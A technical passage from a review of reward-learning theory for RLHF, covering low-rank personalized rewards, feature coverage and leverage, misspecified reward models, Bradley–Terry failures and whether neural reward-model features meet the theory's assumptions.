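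Learning the shared features may also require the same person to compare different kinds of pair. Suppose the rank is 1, and the single shared feature combines accuracy and brevity in unknown proportions. Half of the users compare only pairs that differ in accuracy, and the other half compare only pairs that differ in brevity. The pooled feature-difference covariance covers both directions, but the labels show only how strongly the first half values accuracy and how strongly the second half values brevity. Any proportions can fit these labels if the user weights are changed to compensate. One user with a nonzero weight who compares both kinds of pair many times would be enough to determine the proportions for everyone. Park and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all users' pairs come from the same distribution.

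### A new user whose taste lies outside the subspace

The second stage can fail without any sign of trouble in the labels. Suppose the raw features are accuracy, brevity and humour, and the seen users differ only in how they value accuracy and brevity. The learner therefore leaves humour out of the shared features. A new user cares only about humour, with true weights (0, 0, 1). The responses differ by (1, 0, 0) in half of her comparisons and by (0, 1, 1) in the other half, where the shorter response is also funnier.

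The learner can fit her labels perfectly by giving brevity a weight of 1. It then predicts that she will prefer a short, dull answer to a long, dull one by 1, when she is indifferent. It also predicts that she is indifferent between a funny answer and an equally long dull one, when she prefers the funny one by 1. In the three raw features, a one-unit difference in brevity has infinite leverage, which reveals the gap in the data. The low-rank assumption hides this gap because the same difference has a leverage of only 1.41 in the two shared features. The pessimistic penalty therefore vanishes as she provides more labels, and the learner becomes confident in its wrong predictions.

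*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) estimates a distribution over a new user's weights on the shared features, instead of a single point. This distribution can't represent uncertainty about a feature that the shared set lacks. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) lets users' reward models share structure without requiring a common representation, and proves bounds on the number of samples needed.

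A milder version of this problem affects every user, because the estimated subspace is never exactly right. If it is tilted by an angle α from the true one, a user's weight vector of length B can have a component of length B · sin α outside it. More comparisons from that user cannot recover this component, so the predicted reward difference is off by at least B · sin α for some pair with a feature difference of length 1. With B = 5 and α = 5°, B · sin α is about 0.44, enough to turn an even choice into a predicted 61% preference.

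Park and colleagues' bound accounts for this error. If the estimated shared features of each response are within ε of the true ones, after a suitable rotation, the resulting reward error is at most B · ε by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. They show that ε² is at most of order k²(d + N)/(N · n · B²), and multiplying this by B² gives the first term in their bound.

### Why learning features takes more coverage than learning weights

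When the features are known, two candidate rewards differ by a linear function of those d features. Now suppose that either of two feature maps, φ and φ′, may be the right one, each with d features. If the true reward is θ · φ and a candidate is θ′ · φ′, the candidate's error is

θ · φ − θ′ · φ′ = (θ, −θ′) · (φ, φ′).

This is a linear function of the 2d features formed by joining the two vectors. The relevant leverage is therefore computed from the 2d × 2d covariance of the joined feature differences. The data can cover each map's features well without covering the joined features well.

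For example, let φ be the correctness of an answer and φ′ its apparent confidence, and suppose that the chosen response in every pair is one unit higher in both. A learner who knows which feature matters can easily estimate its weight, because one unit has a leverage of 1. Without that knowledge, the learner cannot tell which feature matters, even though the two features disagree completely about an answer that is confident and wrong. Only pairs on which the two maps make different predictions help to choose between them. If 1% of the pairs differ in correctness alone, a unit of confidence has a leverage of about 10 in the joined features. With 10% such pairs, the leverage falls to about 3.3.

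Any weight vector on the d raw features lies in some k-dimensional subspace, so when A is unknown, the low-rank class contains every linear reward for a given user. The coefficient K in Park and colleagues' theorem is therefore as large for that user as it would be with all d features. Low rank reduces the number of labels needed but not, by itself, the directions that the comparisons must cover.

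Park and colleagues do use the joint covariance of two feature maps, but they assume only that its value in the sample is within 10% of its expected value. They distinguish the maps by also assuming that if two maps give nearly the same rewards on average for a diverse set of users, the maps must nearly agree, up to rotation, on every response. This second assumption fails in the example where correctness and confidence always rise together. For linear maps, Park and colleagues show that it holds when the raw features vary in every direction, which is again a coverage condition.

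The learner cannot discover a feature that never varies within a pair, and adding users does not help if they all see such pairs. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found a milder version of this problem in practice. Ordinary sampling from language models produced candidate responses so similar that alignment methods could not learn some common human preferences from them. The paper's Community Alignment dataset uses sampling that makes the candidates more varied, which made diverse preferences easier to learn.

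### Sharing data between groups

People who contribute little data stand to gain the most from low-rank rewards. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) train one policy to serve the worst-off group among known groups of annotators. They compare their method with MaxMin-RLHF, which has the same aim but fits a separate reward for each group. SharedRep-RLHF instead places a shared linear layer before the groups' own weights.

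Their Lemma 3.3 states that the error in each group's reward, measured with the pooled Σ, shrinks with the total number of comparisons, regardless of the group's share of them. This cannot be true in general. If a group provides no comparisons, its weights do not affect the likelihood, so its fitted weights could be anything, yet the lemma still implies that its reward is accurate. The proof wrongly factors one group's error vector out of a sum over all groups, although each group has its own. The paper's theorems on performance and sample size depend on this lemma. Park and colleagues' bound includes the missing term, k/n, for the user's own comparisons.

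The experiments used simulated preferences. In a film-review task, the majority wanted concise text, while the minority gave 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to conciseness. In a school mathematics task, both groups gave 20% of the weight to correctness, but the majority otherwise wanted short answers and the minority wanted step-by-step questions and explanations. The table shows the minority's average score. A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics.

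| Minority share of data | Reviews, separate rewards | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, separate rewards | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was small, and on mathematics it did harm once the minority reached 15%. The low-rank restriction cannot explain either effect. Restricting the rank saves data only when the rank is smaller than the number of users or groups. There were only two groups, and the shared layer had 2 outputs for reviews and 16 for mathematics. Two weight vectors always fit in a two-dimensional subspace, so on fixed features the shared model can represent every pair of rewards that two separate models can. The differences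 must come from how the networks were trained.

### Accuracy on unseen users

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on users who were absent from the pooling stage. Its clearest success was with simulated users, whose preferences are low-rank by construction because each user scored responses with a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models. With nine comparisons per new user, LoRe predicted 93.3% of preferences correctly in the most diverse population, compared with 86.4% for a single reward. For summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 comparisons from each of 20 real unseen annotators, the figures were 66.7% and 64.3%.

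LoRe's most striking result was on PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. LoRe reached 71.0% accuracy on unseen users with about four comparisons each, ten points above a single reward. But Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in the released code. The code stored the chosen response as plain text and the rejected one as a programming-language list, with brackets and quotation marks, so the formatting revealed which response was chosen. After they fixed the bug, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. They report that correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates that the bug affected the published accuracies, but they did not repeat the tests on simulated users or Reddit summaries.

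A newer method, Reward Basis Decomposition, splits each user's weights into a part common to everyone and a personal deviation. It also allows negative weights. LoRe requires each user's weights to be nonnegative and sum to 1, so with a single shared feature it cannot represent two users with opposite tastes. On simulated users with such tastes, LoRe scored 51% with one feature, against 89% for Reward Basis Decomposition, and needed a second feature to match it.

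On 200 users from Community Alignment, the new method was about 3 percentage points more accurate than the pretrained reward model, which scored 64%. At ranks of 5 and above, LoRe was about 3 points less accurate than the pretrained model. LoRe correctly predicted 99.5% of its training labels but only 61% of the held-out ones, so a low rank alone did not prevent overfitting. At rank 8, LoRe still has to learn about 34,000 parameters from roughly 27,000 training pairs.

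The entire gain came from the part of the reward that all users share. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Eldagla and colleagues then fitted the shared part on 140 users and adapted it to 60 new ones.

| Comparisons per new user | Pretrained reward | Shared reward only | With personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% |
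| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Personal weights never helped on average, but the method can find personal tastes when they are strong and linear in the features. In a test that planted opposite preferences for two groups of users in the PRISM data, with 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The lack of average improvement on the real data could mean that personal tastes are weak, or that these frozen features do not express them linearly.

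Later papers report better results. *PerSPL* (2026) adds responses without preference labels to each user's few comparisons and has the model label them. It reports the highest average accuracy of eight methods on four benchmarks, for seen and unseen users. These labels can help a model make better use of tastes it has already detected, but they add no evidence about features that people's comparisons never tested. Some benchmarks also include few people. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), like LoRe, uses Reddit data from 40 annotators, half of them unseen in training, so the shared features come from only 20 people.

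Even the shared reward is less certain than one would expect from its accuracy. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted each half separately. The two shared weight vectors had almost the same accuracy, and their scores on held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92, but their cosine similarity was only 0.37. The comparisons determined the reward on pairs like these much better than they determined the weights. A policy optimized against one vector could therefore move in a direction that the other does not reward.

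## When the true reward lies outside the class

Most of the guarantees so far assume realizability, meaning that the reward class contains the true reward. If it doesn't, the class is misspecified. Latham and Moharrami warn that putting a linear layer on top of a frozen network does not establish realizability, and that more preference data may not eliminate the approximation error. A small error on the data can also become a large one elsewhere, though leverage limits part of this growth.

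### Error on the data times leverage

Suppose that the learner observes a noisy reward difference for each compared pair instead of a label, so that it can use least squares. No weight vector is exactly right, but some θ gets every compared difference right to within ε. The observation for pair i is then

θ · zᵢ + Δᵢ + noise, with |Δᵢ| ≤ ε.

The least-squares estimate θ̂ differs from θ by the average of Σ⁻¹zᵢ · (Δᵢ + noise) over the pairs. At a new feature difference u, the part of the error that comes from the Δᵢ is therefore at most

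ε · average of |uᵀΣ⁻¹zᵢ| ≤ ε · √(uᵀΣ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹u) = ε · leverage of u.

The inequality holds because an average of absolute values never exceeds the root of the average square. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, use the same steps for data that the learner selects. The true reward difference at u is θ · u plus the model's own error there, Δ(u), so

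total error at u ≤ ε · leverage of u + |Δ(u)| + noise.

Only the noise term shrinks as comparisons accumulate. As in a table of unrelated rewards, the data do not limit Δ(u) at all.

In the accuracy-and-formality dataset, half of the pairs differ by a tenth of a unit of formality. Suppose the linear model understates the more formal response's advantage by 0.05 in each of these pairs. Raising the formality weight by 0.5 would fit the observations as well as the true reward does, so least squares raises it by that amount. The estimated effect of a full unit of formality is then off by 0.5, which is within the leverage bound of 0.05 · 14.1 ≈ 0.71. With 2 million comparisons, the standard error falls to about 0.02, but the error of 0.5 remains.

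No other method can rule out this error from the same data, because the higher weight might be the true one. For noise-free queries, Lattimore and colleagues prove that such growth is unavoidable in general. The growth depends on how much more a change in the weights can affect some unqueried response than any queried one.

### A curved reward

The model's own error at u can be much larger than its error on the data. Suppose the only feature of an answer is its amount of detail, x, and the true reward is 2x − x². More detail raises the reward up to x = 1 and lowers it beyond that. The compared answers have x spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, where the curve is nearly straight.

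The best-fitting line has a slope of 1.6 and is off by less than 0.03 at every x in this range. Extended to x = 2, it predicts a reward 3.2 higher than at x = 0, although the two answers have the same true reward. The single feature direction is covered, since Σ is about 0.027 and x = 2 has a leverage of about 12 relative to x = 0.

The table shows the standard error of this estimated lead under the linear model and under a model with x² as a second feature. The second model contains the true reward, so its estimate centres on the correct value of 0.

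| Comparisons | Linear model (estimate 3.2) | Model with x² (estimate near 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.17 | 2.7 |
| 2 million | 0.017 | 0.27 |
| 200 million | 0.0017 | 0.027 |

With 20,000 comparisons, the linear estimate is off by 18 of its own standard errors. A pessimistic learner choosing among answers with x from 0 to 2 subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the standard error does, so it eventually picks x = 2. That answer is no better than x = 0, and its true reward is 1 below that of the best answer. If x could go up to 3, the learner would pick an answer with a true reward of −3, even though its baseline of x = 0 was available. The guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline doesn't apply here, because it requires the true weights to lie in the confidence set, and no weights produce the true reward.

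The labels contain only weak evidence of the curvature. The linear model's typical error on a compared pair is 0.017, which changes the predicted choice probability by less than half a percentage point. If the learner added an x² term to test for curvature, it would need about 56,000 comparisons before the term's weight of −1 was two standard errors from zero.

### Uncovered directions and wrong models

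An uncovered direction, such as the number of jokes in the earlier example, has infinite leverage, so developers can find it in Σ and know which comparisons to add. But they cannot use Σ to detect a wrong model, because Σ and the leverage are the same for any true reward, linear or curved.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the same distinction for reinforcement learning from fixed data. Pessimism makes the learner too cautious when the features are good but coverage is poor. If the features are wrong, the learner confidently fits the wrong function even with good coverage, and more data do not fix this. The survey recommends checking prediction errors on held-out data, since large or systematically biased errors indicate misspecification.

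A model can pass that check and still have the wrong sign on every weight. In a small example adapted from Lattimore and colleagues, the true weights are (½, −½). Half of the pairs differ by (s, 0) in their features and half by (0, s). The true reward difference is s below the true weights' linear prediction for the first kind of pair and s above it for the second, so the observed differences are −s/2 and s/2. The weights (−½, ½) fit these differences perfectly, even though the linear model with the true weights errs by only s on each pair and s can be arbitrarily small.

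Lattimore and colleagues used this case to show how LinUCB can fail. LinUCB chooses actions one at a time and explores by adding a leverage bonus to each action's estimated reward. After many rounds with the short feature vectors, it has to choose between an action with features (2, 1) and one with features (0, 0). The first action's true reward is about ½ higher, but the fitted weights make its estimated reward ½ lower. By then the bonus is too small to correct the mistake, so the algorithm picks the worse action in every remaining round.

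When the reward class doesn't contain the true reward, the fitted reward depends on which pairs people compared, even with unlimited data. If the compared answers in the curved example had x between 0.3 and 0.4, the fitted slope would be 1.3 instead of 1.6. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows how direct preference optimization (DPO) can go wrong for this reason when the policy class is too restricted to represent the true reward. In its example with three responses and unlimited labels, DPO lowers the expected reward below that of the starting policy, even though the comparisons cover every response. DPO would learn the desired reward if people compared the first two responses far more often than the other pairs.

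### Approximately correct features

The curved reward is badly misspecified at x = 2. Results might be better if some linear reward were within ε of the truth for every response, including those never compared. Research on bandits, where a learner chooses actions and observes their rewards, shows how much this stronger assumption helps.

In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) studied problems with H steps. They proved that a learner may need a number of trials exponential in H to find a near-optimal policy, even if linear functions of d features approximate the values of all policies with an error on the order of √(H/d). This holds even if the learner knows in advance how actions lead from one state to the next. They attribute the difficulty to a mismatch of distributions, since the learner does not know which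 states its predictions need to be accurate on.

The core of the proof is a search for the one response with a reward of 1 when all others have a reward of 0. In a space with many dimensions, a huge number of unit vectors can be nearly perpendicular to each other, so we give each response one of these vectors as its features. If θ is the feature vector of the rewarding response, the linear reward is 1 for that response and within ε of 0 for every other. The same feature map works whichever response is the rewarding one, so it doesn't help the learner find it. With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.2, there is room for about 780 million responses, and the learner has to try about 390 million of them on average.

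Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, explain why approximate features can still be useful despite these lower bounds. With enough dimensions d, features chosen without any knowledge of the reward can reach an error of ε, so reaching that error doesn't show that the features are informative. They show that learning is efficient when ε√d is small, and that the hard case requires ε√d to be at least √(8 · log(number of actions)). If a few features give a very small error, they must contain information about the reward.

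Lattimore and colleagues proved a general upper bound on the loss. The learner queries at most 4d · log log d + 16 well-chosen responses, fits the rewards by least squares, and loses at most 2ε(1 + √(2d)). The factor √d is the largest leverage under the best choice of data, by Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem. For d = 4,096, the learner needs at most about 35,000 queries and loses at most 183ε. An approximation error of ε = 0.001 can therefore cause a loss of up to 0.18.

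The dependence on √d is unavoidable in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, unless the learner tries an enormous number of responses. For d = 4,096, the needle construction shows that guaranteeing a loss below 5ε can take hundreds of millions of queries. Guaranteeing a loss of 10ε takes only about 84 queries.

A learner with a fixed dataset has no such control over leverage. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) notes that when the learner cannot choose the features it observes, the amplification factor can grow with √n instead of being capped at √d. This can happen when the data contain only tiny differences in some direction. If pairs differ by s in that direction, a constant error of ε on them produces an error of ε/s in the corresponding weight.

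This amplification does not occur when new responses come from the same distribution as the data. In that case, Lattimore and colleagues note, the average squared error of least squares is on the order of d/n + ε², with no factor of d on ε². A reward model can therefore do well on held-out comparisons and still be wrong about the responses an optimizer selects.

### Richer features

Adding features can remove misspecification, as x² does in the curved example. But adding x² also raises the leverage of x = 2 from 12 to 190, because answers with x below 0.4 provide little information about curvature. The wrong but confident estimate becomes an uncertain one, as the value of brevity in proofs did when the interaction feature was added. To reduce the uncertainty, people would have to compare more detailed answers.

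If the larger model is still slightly wrong, however, its higher leverage can amplify the remaining error. An error of 0.001 on the data could grow to 0.19 at x = 2. Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, point out that increasing a model's complexity can therefore hurt performance even with infinite data. Extra features improve the √d bound only if they reduce ε faster than √d grows.

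Some feature maps amplify error much less than the worst case. For least squares, the exact factor is the average of |uᵀΣ⁻¹zᵢ| from the derivation above, taken at the worst u. Its counterpart in approximation theory is the Lebesgue constant. Maran and Szepesvári show that for certain smooth kernels this factor grows only logarithmically, while the general bound is the square root of the effective dimension. An error in one region then has little effect on estimates elsewhere. But their main examples assume data spread evenly over the whole domain, unlike extrapolating from x below 0.4 to x = 2.

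Sparsity can also help. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) improved on the √d factor for sparse rewards, though Lattimore and colleagues had earlier been only modestly optimistic that sparsity would help.

### Penalties that do not shrink

LinUCB fails in the reversed-weights case because its bonus vanishes while the model's error remains. Lattimore and colleagues fix this by adding a second bonus, equal to ε times the average of |uᵀΣ⁻¹zᵢ|, which need not shrink as data accumulate. The average loss per round then settles at a level proportional to ε√d, up to a logarithmic factor. A pessimistic learner can subtract the same quantity as a penalty.

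This repair requires knowing ε, which has to be assumed for responses outside the data. In the curved example, the line's error is at most 0.04 on any reward difference in the data. With ε = 0.04, the extra penalty at x = 2 is 0.4, far too little to offset an overestimate of 3.2. Over the whole range from 0 to 2, the best linear model's error is as large as 1. With ε = 1, the penalty is 10 and the learner stays at x = 0, which is safe but gives up the improvement available at x = 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still counts designing objectives robust to misspecification among the field's most important open problems.

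### Robust regression

Another remedy is to give more weight to training examples that are common in the distribution where the model will be used, because a misspecified model's best fit there may differ from its best fit on the training data. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) describes this standard correction. If a policy produced only answers with x between 0.3 and 0.4, reweighting would change the slope from 1.6 to 1.3. If a policy produced x = 2, there would be no training examples to reweight.

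Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that can be used without knowing the new distribution. They first show why least squares fails. Suppose that one candidate function errs by 0.05 everywhere, while another is perfect on 99% of the data and errs by 0.5 on the remaining 1%. Both have the same average squared error, so least squares would choose the second function if its error were even slightly lower. If a policy then produces only responses from that 1%, the function's error on them is 0.5. In general, when C is the largest density ratio between the new distribution and the data, least squares can turn an error of ε into √C · ε, even with infinite data.

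Disagreement-based regression compares each candidate with every rival, but only on examples where their predictions differ by at least 3ε. In the example, this leaves only the 1% on which the second candidate is badly wrong, so that candidate loses. With unlimited data, the typical error under the new distribution is at most √17 · ε, or about 0.21 here, however large C is. With finite data, C still multiplies the error from noise. The method also appears to be computationally intractable as written.

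The protection depends on response-space coverage. Amortila and colleagues point out that, by existing lower bounds, no method can avoid amplification if the data satisfy only feature coverage. The worst-case error is at least on the order of ε times the square root of the largest ratio of uᵀΣ_πu to uᵀΣu. A bounded density ratio ensures that the comparator's responses occur in the data, so large errors on them can be detected. Under feature coverage alone, some of these responses may never occur in the data, and the learner must rely on the model to estimate their rewards.

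### When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong

Even with the right features, the model that links rewards to choices may be wrong. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) names cyclic preferences and differences between annotators as common causes.

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 73%. If the data contain only comparisons of A with B and B with C, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit perfectly. The fitted model predicts that 88% of people prefer A to C, but only 27% do. All leverages are finite, and more labels of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. If people compared all three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards would be equal. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes such a compromise as a projection, meaning the set of rewards whose differences are closest to the observed log-odds in least squares.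 *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves guarantees for misspecified preferences, with an extra term for the approximation error.

Differences between annotators can distort the fitted model even if each annotator's choices follow the model exactly. Suppose that one unit of detail adds 4 to the reward for half of the annotators and nothing for the other half. For pairs that differ by one unit, 74% of choices favour the more detailed answer, so the fitted weight is about 1.05. The model predicts 89% for a difference of two units, but the true figure is 75%, because half of the annotators still choose at random.

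*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) replaces the logistic function with an increasing curve learned from the data. This curve can represent both the 74% and the 75% if the comparisons include both kinds of pair. It cannot represent a cycle, and pairs that differ by only one unit provide no information about the curve's shape at two units.

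## Whether neural reward models have suitable features

The guarantees for linear rewards take the feature map φ as given. In a neural reward model, φ comes from a language model with billions of parameters, and the features have no agreed meaning. The theory is informative about such a model only if these features roughly satisfy its assumptions.

### The last hidden state as a feature map

A language model reads text token by token and computes a vector at each token, called the hidden state, which summarizes the text so far. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual design of a reward model, in which a linear layer turns the hidden state at the last real token of the response into a single number. If h(x, y) is this hidden state, the reward is

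r(x, y) = θ · h(x, y) + b.

The constant b cancels in every comparison, so this is a linear reward with φ = h. The linear layer is called the head, and the rest of the network is the backbone. The number of features d is the length of h, which is 2,048 for Gemma-2B and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) calls h a "preference representation" once the network has been trained on comparisons.

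This design makes the fitted reward linear in h, but the theory requires people's preferences to be nearly linear in h too. h must also represent responses by their meaning rather than their wording. If paraphrasing a response changes h in a direction along which no compared pair differs, the paraphrase's estimated reward is unreliable, even though the data contain a response with the same meaning.

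Finally, the reward must depend on few enough directions for the data to cover. When the compared responses have similar rewards, the typical error of a fitted reward difference on the data is about 2√(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. With 4,096 features and 20,000 comparisons, the error is about 0.9, which is enough to predict a 71% preference between two responses with equal rewards. If only 100 directions mattered and we knew which ones, the error would be about 0.14.

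### Training the backbone along with the head

Developers usually train the whole network. For example, *CRISP* (2026) adds a randomly initialized linear head to language models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, then trains the head and backbone together for two epochs. Latham and Moharrami warn that their confidence bound does not automatically apply to jointly trained or overparameterized reward models.

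Candidate reward models with different backbones have different feature maps, so the reward class is not linear in any fixed set of d features. The confidence ellipsoid contains weight vectors for a single backbone, and the true reward may require a different backbone.

The feature-difference covariance Σ also loses its meaning. With fixed features, it depends only on which pairs people compare, but training makes it depend on the labels too, because it reshapes h to fit them. In an extreme case, the backbone outputs the fitted reward r̂ as its only feature. Σ is then the average squared fitted difference on the data, and the leverage of any new pair is its fitted difference divided by the typical one. If the typical difference is 2, a pair in which r̂ puts gibberish 4 above a good answer has a leverage of only 2. With 20,000 comparisons, the formula gives this estimate a standard error of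 a few hundredths, regardless of its actual error.

Developers can remove both problems by freezing the backbone before anyone uses the labels. They can also do so by training the backbone on one set of comparisons and fitting a new head to another. The features are then fixed for the second set, so Zhu and colleagues' lemma applies to it, provided the true reward is linear in the learned features.

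A second way to recover the theory is to assume that training stays in a nearly linear regime. In a very wide network, each parameter moves so little that the reward remains close to its first-order approximation around the initial parameters W₀:

r(x, y; W) ≈ r(x, y; W₀) + (W − W₀) · g(x, y),

where g is the gradient of the reward with respect to all parameters at W₀. The gradient is a fixed feature map with one feature per parameter, so the kernel theory applies, with the effective dimension in place of d. The hidden state h is only the part of g that belongs to the head's weights.

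Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use this regime to justify measuring uncertainty with h alone. Their Theorem 3.1 bounds the reward error by a multiple of a leverage computed from h, plus a constant. The theorem assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that its kernel matrix is positive definite, which means the network could fit any rewards on the training responses. They note in support that earlier work on language models made similar assumptions, but this does not establish that a network of ordinary width stays nearly linear during fine-tuning. Their leverage also uses the features of individual responses instead of differences within pairs, so it can make an uncovered direction look covered.

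Joint training might still find good features, though this isn't guaranteed. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study repeated rounds in which the learner refits φ and the reward, then shifts the response distribution towards high-reward responses. They prove that the information φ discards need not shrink from one round to the next, and that the process can settle only where the reward is constant on the data. The second result depends on the shifting distribution, because any reward that still scores responses differently keeps changing that distribution. On a fixed dataset, joint training can settle at a useful reward, but a low loss on the compared pairs is weak evidence that the features are suitable for other responses.

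### Reward models on frozen features

*Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen et al., 2025) compared frozen and fine-tuned backbones. Gold reward models labelled between 500 and 10,000 response pairs for prompts about helpfulness or harmlessness. Some of the reward models trained on these labels used frozen Gemma-2B embeddings, with a small neural network or decision trees as the head. Others were fine-tuned language models, including Gemma-2B.

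On harmlessness, the frozen features consistently matched the fine-tuned models. They also did as well or better when labels were few or noisy. On helpfulness, they fell behind fine-tuned Gemma-2B, which gained more from additional and more accurate labels. Either the frozen embeddings lack some information about helpfulness, or they hold it in a form that small heads cannot extract from 10,000 pairs. The heads on the frozen features were nonlinear, so a failure of linearity cannot explain the gap.

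Results with strictly linear heads are similarly mixed. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a linear head on the frozen chat model gemma-2-9b-it with 550,000 comparisons. The head ranked 75.9% of pairs correctly on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The same procedure reached 86.2% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama backbone that had already been trained as a reward model. The two backbones differ in other ways, but the results suggest that reward training improves the features. Such training also makes the theory harder to apply, because human labels have then shaped φ.

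A reward model with frozen features can also fail on its training data. *OR Else* (2026) put a head with about a million parameters on a frozen 1-billion-parameter Llama model, compressed to 4 bits per weight. After three epochs on 8,000 pairs, the model ranked only 60–61% of those pairs correctly. Poor response coverage cannot be the cause, because the model was tested on the pairs it was trained on. The labels may have been noisy, the features poor or the training too short.

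In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), linear heads on frozen vision-language models became strong reward models after training on altered image captions. The signals a head picked up depended on the layer that supplied its features and on the training comparisons, and models with similar benchmark scores could have different strengths. Higher accuracy on preference pairs did not always lead to better best-of-n selection. Retraining on verified outputs of the policy improved caption selection but lowered benchmark accuracy. Even with good features, then, the comparisons still need to cover the kinds of response that a policy will produce.

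### New wording and new domains

With a frozen backbone, it is possible to calculate how one comparison affects the reward of a response nobody compared. Razin and colleagues show that a gradient step on a comparison changes the reward of an unseen response with hidden state h′ by

η · p · h′ · (h(chosen) − h(rejected)),

where η is the learning rate and p is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. The comparison therefore helps to rank an unseen pair correctly if the two feature differences point in similar directions, whether or not the responses share any words. When the training pairs are separable, the weights converge in direction to the max-margin separator, the vector that ranks every training pair correctly by the widest margin. The head then ranks correctly every unseen pair that this separator ranks correctly.

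They first tested this with statements that a model could agree or disagree with. They wrote four responses expressing agreement and four expressing disagreement, and trained reward models to prefer agreement. Models with a linear head ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while DPO's implicit reward models, trained on the same data, ranked only about 2% correctly. For the linear heads, the separator correctly ranked all paraphrased pairs with instruction-tuned models and roughly 97% with base models. But agreement is a simple feature, and the test used only a few handwritten responses.

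A larger test used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained every parameter, so the test also shows whether conclusions from the frozen case still hold under joint training. One set of models learned from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and another from RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions.

| Training data | Test data | Linear head | Implicit reward |
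|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | other mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The linear heads performed much better than chance on new wording, and better than the implicit rewards. But on paraphrased and translated chat they lost about a third of their advantage over chance. Some of this loss may be legitimate, since paraphrasing can remove differences in style that influenced the original labels.

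The results across domains are evidence against a general-purpose φ. Linear heads trained on mathematics were no better than chance on chat and code. Poor coverage is a likely explanation, because pairs that differ mainly in mathematical correctness provide little information about tone or helpfulness. Coverage does not explain why implicit rewards trained on chat beat linear heads by ten points on mathematics and code, since both types learned from the same comparisons and started from the same language models. Razin and colleagues leave the cause open.

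*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had earlier tested new prompts and new responses separately. For new prompts, it switched from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles. For new responses, it kept the UltraFeedback prompts but used answers from a different language model. The separation matters for coverage because a new prompt may require interaction features that a new response to an old prompt does not.

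### How many directions matter

Luo and colleagues also applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to the differences between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses. On two backbones that were already reward models, a head pointing along the top direction did as well on RewardBench as a trained head. It scored 73.5% on the smaller model and 86.9% on the larger, while the trained head scored 73.3% and 86.2%.

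Luo and colleagues give a mathematical argument that a preference direction should be a principal component, but it contains a sign error. Once the feature differences are centred on zero, the expected log-likelihood of a weight vector w of length 1 is approximately

−log 2 − wᵀΣw/8.

This is highest in the direction of least variation. A better explanation for their result is that the backbones had already been trained to separate good responses from bad ones along the reward direction, so that direction came to account for most of the variation.

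When they combined directions to adapt to a new preference, accuracy stopped improving beyond about 100 of the 2,048 directions. The method had at most a few dozen labels to weight the directions, too few to make use of many weak ones, so this plateau does not show that human preferences have only 100 dimensions.

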